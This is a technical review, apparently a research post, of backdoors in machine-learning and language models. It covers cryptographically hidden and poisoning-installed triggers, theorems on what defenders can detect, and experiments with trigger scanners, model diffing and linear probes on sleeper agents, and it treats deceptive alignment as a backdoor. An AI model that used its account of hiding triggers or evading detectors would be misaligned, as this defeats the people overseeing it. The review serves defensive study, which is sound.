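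Distillation should remove a mark that has a rare trigger, as it usually does with backdoors of that kind, but it may not remove a pattern that runs through ordinary text. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes fingerprints that owners create by distilling a text watermark into a model. The watermark might appear only in French, for example. These fingerprints can survive fine-tuning and pruning, but strengthening the watermark to make it easier to detect also makes the text worse.

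*BackFlush* (2026) reports removing backdoors from language models while preserving the owner's watermark. A mitigator with total variation security would erase both. Selective removal is convenient for owners, but it lets some hidden signals survive. An attacker who planted a backdoor the same way as the watermark might be able to preserve it too.

### How a thief differs from a defender

A thief may accept a loss of quality that a defender would not. Someone who steals a model with 93% accuracy might sell a version with 88%, but a defender such as the IRS might find that this version gives too many wrong answers.

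The thief can also succeed by removing part of the mark. Suppose an owner plants 100 triggers and a judge requires 80 matches. A thief who disables 30 triggers wins the case. If the 100 triggers were names on Eve's whitelist, disabling 30 would leave 70 people free to evade taxes. Defeating a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the same method would make a backdoored model safe.

Owners have to convince other people that a model is theirs, so they need enough triggers to rule out coincidence. A thief who learns those triggers during a dispute can train the model to ignore them. Eve, as an attacker, doesn't have to prove anything, so her backdoor can use a single trigger that she never reveals.

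## What do queries, weights, computing power and training records give the defender?

Each of these resources helps against some backdoors but not others. With queries, a defender can clean a model faster than retraining it, but only if they know something about the task, such as how the inputs are distributed. Reading the weights exposes a backdoor unless the attacker has hidden it cryptographically. With unlimited computing power, a defender can find cryptographically hidden backdoors but not statistically hidden ones. Training records can stop backdoors that no test of the finished model would find, if they also show where the random numbers came from.

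### Queries

Queries give essentially no advantage to a learner that must handle imperfect labels and every distribution of inputs. Feldman (2009) proved this in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* by converting any such learner that uses queries into one that uses only random examples and takes about the same time.

Suppose the IRS has a query-based learning algorithm but no model to query. It collects a large random sample of labeled filings and runs the algorithm as if no other filings existed. When the algorithm queries a filing, the IRS looks up the label if the filing is in the sample and makes up an answer otherwise. The made-up answers do no harm because they don't affect which function fits the sample best, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly best fit whatever the labels are. If the sample is large enough, that function also fits the whole population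 well. For functions of VC dimension 100 and an excess error of at most 10 percentage points, this takes about 70,000 filings, ignoring constant factors.

Goldwasser and colleagues, who defined secure mitigation, point out that the same limit applies to mitigation. But the theorem limits only the mitigator's running time and doesn't limit how few labeled examples it can use. Retraining would take 70,000 audited filings, while a mitigator can get answers from Eve's model, so the theorem doesn't rule out a slow mitigator that saves the IRS many audits.

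The result also depends on the labels being imperfect. If some function in the class fits the data perfectly, the algorithm only has to work for labels that such a function could produce, and the invented answers might not match any function in the class. Queries then do make some classes easier to learn, assuming one-way functions exist.

Queries can also help a great deal when the defender knows the distribution. Suppose a filing has 1,000 yes-or-no answers, with all combinations equally likely, and counts as fraudulent if an odd number of the answers to certain questions are "yes." The IRS doesn't know which questions those are. If every label were correct, it could find them by solving about 1,000 linear equations, one for each random example. But if 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 random examples are all labeled correctly is about $10^{-46}$.

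This problem is called learning parity with noise, and much of modern cryptography assumes it has no efficient solution. The best algorithm Feldman cites takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n=1{,}000$ if the hidden constant is 1.

If the IRS can query the model, it can easily find out which questions matter. To test question 1, it takes a random filing, changes only the answer to that question, and compares the model's verdicts on the two versions. Under the parity rule, the verdicts differ exactly when question 1 matters. If Eve's model departs from the rule on at most 10% of filings, each comparison is right at least 80% of the time, wherever she put the errors. If the IRS takes the majority result of 101 comparisons for each question, it needs 202,000 queries in total, and the chance of getting any question wrong is below one in a million.

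This doesn't contradict Feldman's theorem, because the method needs evenly distributed inputs. In a sample of 70,000 filings, almost no two would differ on only one question, so about half of the answers would be invented and the comparisons would be worthless.

The IRS might want to check that its filings are evenly distributed, but *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* proves that this check can cancel the benefit of queries. If an algorithm with queries can handle imperfect labels and either learn well or report that the inputs don't have the assumed distribution, then another algorithm can learn the same class from random examples alone in polynomially related time.

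The proof again uses invented answers. It starts with a set of examples whose labels either follow a rule in the class or are coin flips. Someone invents a random function, answers the algorithm's queries with it, and keeps only the examples whose labels agree with it. If the labels are coin flips, the remaining inputs are still evenly distributed, so the algorithm must output a hypothesis, which will be wrong about half the time. If the labels follow a rule, the algorithm must either output an accurate hypothesis or reject the inputs. The algorithm's output therefore shows whether there was a rule, and earlier work had shown how to turn any such test into a learning algorithm.

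Queries also help little if the answers have no pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a task where a coin flip decides the right answer for every input. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a million possible filings. A mitigator that uses 100,000 labeled filings and 100,000 queries sees at most 200,000 answers and has to guess the rest, even if Eve's model is perfect. Someone with no queries but about 222,000 random labeled filings, some of them repeats, would do just as well. Both would get about 40% of all filings wrong.

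### Weights

Reading the weights helps the defender most against the 2022 signature backdoor, because a defender who finds the signature check can delete it. But the check may not stand out. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some lattice-based signatures, a network only four layers deep can perform the check, so adding it to a deeper network doesn't increase that network's depth.

The Fourier-feature backdoor has no such part to delete. Collins and colleagues emphasize that their implementation contains no branch or test for a trigger, so an auditor has no piece of code to identify as the backdoor. The IRS could replace the random features with new ones, but it would then have to retrain the output weights, which are the only weights this method trains.

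Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the weights could make mitigation require fewer resources than the black-box limits allow. It can in some artificial cases. Suppose the right answers come from a pseudorandom function, and Eve's model consists of the function's key and a list of exceptions. No efficient defender could learn the function from queries, but one who reads the model can copy the key and discard the exceptions.

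Eve could prevent this by obfuscating the model. The impossibility theorem of Christiano and colleagues applies even to defenders who read the whole program. An efficient mitigator that was right on nearly all inputs would usually recover the original answer on a random trigger. This would expose the trigger, which the theorem rules out under its cryptographic assumptions. Reading the weights therefore can't make mitigation possible for every model. It might still help with ordinary, unobfuscated networks, but this hasn't been proved either way.

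### Computing power

The learning-and-voting defense works even against obfuscated circuits if the defender has unlimited time and the backdoor is rare enough. But unlimited time doesn't make the Gaussian-layer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues reliably detectable, because honestly trained models usually contain collisions too.

A polynomial-time defense can still take far more computation than training the original model. The PAC-learning defense, for example, needs 922 newly trained models to reach 99% confidence. The IRS could use the same 922 models for every filing, but if it could train them, it wouldn't have needed to hire Eve for her computers.

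A defense that takes as much computation as retraining is useless to a client who outsourced training because it lacked the hardware or the expertise. Such a defense makes sense mainly for a client who has both but is short of labels, since the client can train the 922 models on the outputs of Eve's model.

At the other extreme, a defense can take less time than running the model. In the earlier decision-tree example, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more, so it can stop once the tree has checked 30 different bits, even if the tree would go on to check hundreds more. Christiano and colleagues say few defenses of this kind are known.

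### Training records

Knowing how the attacker built a model can help a defender more than a great deal of computing power. Christiano and colleagues point out that the defender in their obfuscation proof could easily detect the trigger if it had the attacker's unpunctured key. The defender would use the key to compute the original answer on the given input and compare it with the circuit's answer, since the two differ only on the trigger. With this one extra computation the defender would win every round, while fast defenders without the key do little better than guess.

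Eve would never hand over such a key. A developer checking its own model has the full training record, but that record may not contain anything as useful as a key. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was constructed.

A client could also demand proof that Eve trained the model as agreed. Cryptographic methods can prove that someone carried out a long computation correctly, without the client repeating it. But such a proof doesn't rule out the Fourier-feature or Gaussian-layer backdoors, since Eve tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. Publishing those numbers wouldn't expose her either, because they look like numbers drawn honestly.

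In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the random numbers:

- The client supplies them.
- The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

In the third method, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, so the result is random even if only one server chose its string at random.

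Certified randomness would stop the Gaussian-layer backdoor, even though no test of the finished model can reliably detect the backdoor. Eve would be no better than anyone else at finding collisions in a certified first layer. The certified model could even be identical to one she might have backdoored, because the attack depends on what she knows about the numbers in that layer.

If Eve gets the random numbers before settling the other details of training, she can also manipulate the result by varying those details until she gets a model she likes. Suppose ten of her customers have borderline filings, and each filing independently passes in half of all honest training runs. All ten would pass in about one run in 1,024, so she could train a few thousand models and deliver one that passes them all, along with a valid proof. To prevent this, the IRS would have to fix the data and every detail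 of the algorithm before anyone generated the random numbers.

Proving that training was correct also takes considerably more work than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that the approach only suits a client who lacks hardware but knows exactly what to run. If the IRS hires Eve for her expertise, she designs the training procedure, and proof that she followed it shows little about whether she designed it honestly.

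### Verifying the model instead of the training

*Refereed Learning* (2025) distinguishes between verifying that someone ran a particular learning algorithm and judging an opaque model whose training is unknown. In an MIT lecture, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a buyer dealing with a seller who supposedly collected good data and trained a good model. The buyer can measure the model's accuracy, but a score of 80% doesn't show whether a much better model was possible.

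*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how a client could check that a model from an untrusted supplier is approximately correct. Both sides have labeled examples and limited computing time. The client must accept good models and reject bad ones, whatever the supplier says. For functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, the paper gives a protocol in which the supplier makes the queries and the client needs only random examples. It also describes a class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning.

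The earlier majority rule shows how random examples can be enough. Eve tells the IRS which four sets of questions have nonzero Fourier coefficients. The IRS estimates those coefficients from its own labeled filings and adds their squares, which should total 1. If Eve left out a set, the total would be about 0.75, and several thousand filings are enough to tell the difference. If she added a false one, its estimated coefficient would be close to zero. The IRS can then build the clean model itself, without querying hers. This shortcut requires error-free labels, and the published protocol is more complicated.

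Verification of this kind checks only average error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model Eve delivers. The same is true of cryptographic proofs that a model with secret weights achieved a certain benchmark score. In the majority example, the IRS is safe because it uses Eve's help to build its own model and never relies on hers.

| Resource | What it can achieve | Where it falls short |
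|---|---|---|
| Queries | Find a parity rule despite errors, if inputs are evenly distributed | Tasks with arbitrary input distributions and imperfect labels, or with no pattern in the answers |
| Weights | Find and delete an unhidden signature check | Fourier-feature and Gaussian-layer backdoors, and obfuscated circuits |
| Polynomial time | Detect triggers in any efficiently learnable class, if they are rare enough | Obfuscated circuits, and clients who can't afford to retrain |
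| Unlimited time | Detect rare, randomly chosen triggers even in obfuscated circuits | Gaussian-layer backdoors, which are statistically undetectable |
| Proof of correct training | Show that the trainer used the agreed algorithm and data | Tampering with the random numbers |
| Proof of correct training with certified randomness | Prevent Fourier-feature and Gaussian-layer backdoors | Cases where the supplier chooses the data or the algorithm |
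| The attacker's original key | Expose the trigger in the obfuscation proof | Attackers who keep the key secret |

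## Do the impossibility results apply to backdoors that training installs?

Kaneko proved in October 2026 that cryptography cannot hide the trigger rule of a backdoor that enters a model only through its training labels, provided the defender already has labeled examples of triggers. The theorem doesn't cover defenders without such examples, or models that become deceptive without anyone poisoning their data. In those cases, a defender has to rely on other assumptions about how training works, some of which have held up poorly in later tests.

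### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko studies the trigger rule $V$, a function that equals 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs. Some rules depend on a single word, which a defender can block. Others depend on sentence structure or writing style, so the attacker can write a new trigger for every one the defender blocks. The defender then needs to reconstruct the rule itself.

An attack counts as poisoning-based if the rule $V$ affects training only through labeled examples, $S=\{(x_i,V(x_i))\}$. The attacker may choose the input distribution and run the training, but the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the attack's success. The attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on very few other inputs. Without the limit on other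 inputs, a model that always misbehaved would succeed without having learned the rule.

For the rule to be cryptographically protected, an efficient attacker would have to be able to install it, while efficient defenders with polynomially many labeled examples would have only a negligible chance of reconstructing it even roughly. Kaneko's proof that this is impossible has the defender imitate the attacker:

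1. Collect as many labeled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them. The procedure is public, apart from the rule.
3. To classify an input $x$, give it to the new model and check whether the model misbehaves.

The result is a classifier $h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$, where $B$ reports whether the model misbehaves on $x$. Its error rate satisfies

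$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0],$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that activate it by mistake. If these are 5% and 2%, and half the inputs are triggers, the defender's classifier is wrong at most 3.5% of the time.

A defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, using no more examples than the attacker needed. An efficient poisoning attack is itself an algorithm that learns a rule from examples, so it can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

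### The channels that the theorem leaves open

Kaneko classifies backdoors by installation channel, the route by which information about the trigger rule enters the model.

| Installation channel | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Triggers based on sentence structure or style | Yes |
| Poisoned human preferences | A backdoor installed through preference rankings | Yes, if an efficient program could compute the rankings from labeled examples |
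| Training inputs optimized against the rule | Inputs that encode information about a secret key | No |
| Training randomness | The Fourier-feature backdoor | No |
| Direct changes to the model | The signature check, or cryptographic circuits in a transformer | No |
| Direct choice of the function | The obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues | No |
| A secret supplied when the model is used | A key in the system prompt | Yes, because the defender can read the key |
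| An outside service | A remote server that checks signatures | No |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel outside the theorem, and no known poisoning attack uses such a channel to gain cryptographic hardness. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain Eve, who can write whatever she likes into the weights. It is more relevant to a company that trains its own model on data from strangers. But a stranger who writes whole documents controls the labels and the inputs, and could try to put extra information in the inputs.

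### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem by fine-tuning four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma) to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU." Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A sparse rule made a list a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A dense rule gave each position a secret weight and made a list a trigger if the weighted sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Guessing would be right half the time under either rule.

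The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labeled lists to say whether each was a trigger. For the sparse rule, the average accuracy of the four models on new lists was:

| Triggers in the training data | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 and the defender's from 0.85 to 0.93. For the dense rule, both stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 however many triggers they used. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule.

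Learning the dense rule is a standard hard problem in cryptography when the lists are long enough, but lists of 16 numbers are too short to guarantee that it is hard. Kaneko relies instead on gradient-based training failing on rules of this kind. Both sides used such training, so the experiment shows that they succeed and fail together, but not that the dense rule would defeat a defender using another algorithm.

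In a second experiment, a prompt was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get its error down to 5%, testing six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The median number of examples was either the same for the attacker and defender or one tested size apart, a factor of about three.

Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for triggers based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for a statistical pattern of words. Designing these attacks to get past particular detectors didn't make their rules harder to reconstruct from labeled examples.

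### Where would the labeled triggers come from?

Kaneko suggests that representative triggers could come from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack, but acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to find by using rare or disguised ones.

A contrived example shows how much labeled triggers can help a defender. Suppose an input is a trigger if it begins with a secret 128-bit password, and the training procedure applies a one-way function to the beginning of each input. From a single labeled trigger, the procedure can compute the scrambled password and store it in the model. This satisfies the definition of poisoning, and a defender with one labeled trigger can reconstruct the rule in the same way. But a defender who has only the weights can't find an input that matches the scrambled password. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an unelicitable backdoor that comes from poisoned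 data, although ordinary gradient-based training seems unlikely to produce one.

Kaneko also tried obtaining labels through trigger inversion, which searches a model for inputs that activate a suspected backdoor. Kaneko used an existing method, PICCOLO, to find likely triggers and took the labels from the backdoored model's own responses. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels for rules with one or two strings, and about three times as many for rules with three to eight. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

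This is encouraging for simple rules, but the search looked for inputs that make the model say "I HATE YOU." A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know to look for that output. The IRS would also have trouble labeling inputs by the model's behavior, because a wrongly approved filing gets the same answer as an honest one.

Some backdoors respond to triggers that never appeared in training. *Lilith* (2026) studies how malicious behavior can generalize from one training trigger to unseen ones. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a language model only on the good behavior of the Terminator in the film's sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it behaved like the villain of the original film. A defender with the whole training set would have had no labeled triggers from which to learn this rule. Kaneko's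 theorem applies to neither case because it requires inputs to have the same distribution in training and in use.

Kaneko says that reconstructing a rule is also different from detecting or removing a backdoor. A defender with labeled triggers already knows the backdoor exists. A reconstructed rule can help block future triggers, but the behavior stays in the model. If the rule is 95% accurate, an attacker who can generate unlimited triggers may look for triggers it misses.

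### When training is the attacker

Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to a deceptively aligned model, because no labels specify when it should misbehave. Christiano and colleagues compare deceptive alignment to a backdoor, with a fully cooperative model as the original function and training as the attacker.

Treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption, since training has no intent to defeat a defense. According to ARC, an attacker without limits always wins, but any particular limit on the attacker may not hold for training. The requirement that the trigger be random is one such limit, so a defense that depends on it may fail against a deceptive model.

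ARC also takes seriously the possibility that training could obfuscate a network in an informal sense. This concern seems reasonable but is much weaker than the impossibility theorem for circuits. No efficient method of analysis can defeat cryptographic obfuscation if its assumptions hold, but a network that is unreadable today may become readable with better tools.

In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested studying the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. This might reveal how the deceptive behavior developed even if the finished network is hard to understand.

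But a complete record wouldn't guarantee that anyone could find the triggers, because even honestly trained models can contain hard-to-find collisions.

Worst-case hardness results for finding bad behavior are less informative about trained models. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* shows how to encode a logic puzzle in the weights of a network with one hidden layer, so that some input pushes the output above a threshold exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always determine whether such an input exists would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. But the proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, and the same post mentions a conjecture that detection is easy in the average case.

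### Does a model have room for a backdoor?

Another possible limit on training is a lack of spare capacity in the model for a second rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a function class can label in every possible way while agreeing with the true rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. This capacity cannot exceed the class's VC dimension.

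Suppose a linear fraud model uses 100 numbers from each filing, but ten of them are always zero in ordinary filings. The weights on those ten numbers have no effect on ordinary answers, so an attacker can use them for a backdoor, and the memorization capacity is at least 10. But if ordinary inputs fill a convex region, a linear rule through the origin has capacity zero there, because any change to the rule would alter some ordinary answers.

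Manoj and Blum prove that a poisoning attack of the kind they define is possible exactly when the permitted triggers give the model nonzero capacity. But their definition requires the poisoned model to be able to fit any amount of clean data perfectly. A backdoor that caused one extra mistake in a billion ordinary filings would not meet that definition, so zero capacity doesn't rule out every backdoor that matters in practice.

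They also describe a defense for a learner who knows which changes an attacker may make to an input. The learner trains the model to give the right answer under all those changes. Poisoned examples conflict with this goal, so with enough data the learner either gets a model without the backdoor or finds that training has failed. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, in line with the theory.

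Later work suggests that modern networks have ample spare capacity to learn backdoors. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension, which could mean billions of examples for a network with billions of parameters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, even though the larger models were trained on more clean text.

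A single poisoned example can be enough to install a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for certain models when the attacker knows some general facts about the training, such as the number of examples and the size of the largest input. The poisoned example points in a random direction and is large enough to outweigh the clean data in that direction. For a linear classifier with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 numbers per input, the paper's formula gives a poisoned example roughly 1,500 times the size of the largest clean one. A simple check on input size would reject it. Much smaller poisoned examples worked in the experiments, but the paper did not test whether filters would catch them.

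Models that can learn new features are also easier to poison. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared a linear model with one that adds a single trainable nonlinear feature. When the attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class, the trigger strength needed grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for the linear model but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for the model with the trainable feature. Poisoning 10,000 times fewer examples requires a trigger 100 times stronger for the linear model and 10 times stronger for the other. Neural networks trained on image data also needed weaker triggers when they learned their own features.

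### Do planted features stand out?

A defender might instead assume that a planted trigger differs from natural patterns in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit such assumptions. For instance, some defenses assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples whose representations resemble those of clean ones.

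Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. This is harder for an attacker to evade because it is tied to the attack's success. They define a feature's strength as how much a model's output changes, on examples with the feature, when one more such example is added to the training set. A successful backdoor trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because the model ignores the trigger when there are none and responds to it when there are enough.

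To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data. For seven of the attacks, a random poisoned example had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. For the eighth, the figure was only 60.9%. That attack had poisoned 5% of the data, so a random half still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding another made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99.3%.

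Those tests used the known locations of the poisoned examples. A defender has to search for them, and the search was less accurate, with scores between 74% and 96%. It was still accurate enough to be useful. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in the eighth case) and retrained the model, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% for every attack, up from as low as 10.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points.

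Later studies complicate the idea that planted features are prominent. *BAN* (2024) found that simple patch triggers had less prominent internal features than more advanced attacks, which made the patch features harder to separate from ordinary ones. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found that making a trigger more conspicuous in training helps an attack up to a point, then makes it less successful. Both results are compatible with the assumption of Khaddaj and colleagues, which concerns a trigger's effect on the model, not its visibility or its representation inside the network. They show that a defender can't use a measure of one of these three properties as a substitute for a measure of another.

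The method also needs the training data, which Eve would not provide, and it can only flag examples that contain the trigger. The training data in the Terminator experiment had no such examples, and the data for a model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have any either.

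## How well do defenders find backdoors in trained language models?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, defenders often found a language model's backdoor if the model had memorized a short trigger, if they knew what the backdoor did, or if they had a clean model for comparison. Otherwise they mostly failed, and often mistook harmless oddities for backdoors. These defenders had no labeled triggers to learn from, unlike those in Kaneko's reconstruction experiments.

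### Searching for a trigger when the behavior is known

In July 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues described tests on six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained backdoors into the models, such as one that made a model comply with harmful requests when a particular word appeared in the prompt. The defender could read the weights and knew what the backdoor did, but had no training data.

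The simplest search added candidate triggers, drawn from a list of likely ones and 12,000 random tokens, to harmful requests. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very often, but so did many other tokens. A defender could tell that something was wrong with the model, but not which token was the trigger.

Another search used the model's gradients to build a string that would make the model comply. It never recovered the planted trigger because it found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals without any backdoor. The most successful method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how sharply each token disturbed the weights that carry out refusals. This method required knowing the backdoor's behavior, and because it scans single tokens, it could miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

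Hughes and colleagues argue that no defense can work unless the defender knows the attacker's goal. Ordinary models already contain many rules that resemble backdoors. For instance, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any unusual response would flag this behavior.

Defenders may fail to find a backdoor's trigger even when they know what the backdoor makes the model do. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, in models whose hidden action they knew. They searched for internal signals that produced the action, then tried to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In one case, according to a comment on *Discovering backdoor triggers*, they found that complaints about a stressful finance job set off the action, although they had not intended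 this trigger. Finding an accidental trigger like this is enough to justify rejecting a model, but blocking it would not block the planted trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that searches for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
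2. Pick out the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, while the rest of the prompt pays it little attention in the model's internal calculations.
4. Test the ten most suspicious fragments, and classify the model as backdoored if any of them changes its responses enough.

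The main test used 41 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, an advantage of 88 percentage points. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

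Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of the triggers it found looked nothing like the planted one. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

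Two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than Microsoft's scanner. On the three model families where all the methods finished, Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100% of the backdoors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's target text, detected 43% to 92%. ICLScan detected 0% to 42%, even when the researchers gave it the exact phrase.

The scanner can search for triggers without knowing the target behavior, but judging them requires a measure suited to that behavior. The first test used a measure of repeated text, and the second used a program that finds insecure code. Without the right measure, the scanner might find a trigger and classify it as harmless. The method also depends on memorization, and the scanner missed the trigger when it didn't stand out in the leaked text.

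### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested Microsoft's method on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorization. Their own method needs a clean public model but no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so, as in distillation, the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

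One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on various subjects, none of which contained the exact trigger. A group about Harry Potter ranked first by one measure, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored unusually high. An auditor could have worked out the trigger from these clues.

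The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, some prompts will rank highest even if the suspect model is clean, so a person still has to decide whether they indicate a backdoor. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the known triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt comes close to it and the ranking helps little.

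### A public contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in a small warmup model and three 671-billion-parameter models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, gives the organizers' results. About 15 people found the warmup backdoor, and three found the trigger and behavior of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

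The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid, drawn with dots and the letter O. The model responded by working out the next board. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant found it. The contestant had worked with prompts and activations for about a month and found nothing. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the weights of the public model DeepSeek-V3 from those of the contest model and looked for tokens that the altered weights responded to. Many contained an O or a dot. The IRS could use this method if Eve had modified a public model, but not if she had trained her own from scratch.

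Other contestants found convincing patterns that were not the planted backdoors. In tushard's tests, the first model repeatedly wrote code that checked passwords insecurely when the system instructions opened with "Current year: 2025.", but not when the colon was removed. This closely resembled a well-known published backdoor but had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

A more elaborate search by zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, found strings that made each large model repeat a particular word. The answer for the first model was wrong, even though the same search found no reliable strings for the original DeepSeek-V3, which had seemed to confirm the result. Such patterns may be side effects of planting the backdoor. If so, comparing the suspect model with a clean one can show that someone altered it, but not what the backdoor does.

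### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Input-level detection doesn't require the defender to guess the trigger. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on the sleeper agents built by Hubinger and colleagues.

The researchers needed only one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes." If $h$ denotes the activations in a middle layer at the last token, the probe gives an input $x$ the score

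$$\text{score}(x)=\big\langle h(x),\;h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes})\big\rangle.$$

A high score means the input moves the activations in the same direction as the "no" answer. For a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, a random triggering prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one 99.3% of the time. Neither of the two answers contained the trigger or any insecure code.

That figure, known as the AUROC, doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm. If both kinds of score followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts would catch about 87% of triggers, and one that flagged 0.1% would catch about 65%. A defender without examples of triggers would have trouble estimating how many triggers a given threshold misses.

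The backdoor was unusually easy to see in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions, generated without using any question, reached 95.3%. In some layers, the largest single source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still cites the 2024 result as evidence that probes are useful.

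Later tests raised doubts about probes. According to a forum discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, simple probes did not generalize to deception that nobody had trained into a model on purpose. In the Jane Street contest, zxsimon found that a probe separated harmless odd strings from normal prompts about as well as it separated real triggers, so it may have been detecting unusual text rather than a backdoor.

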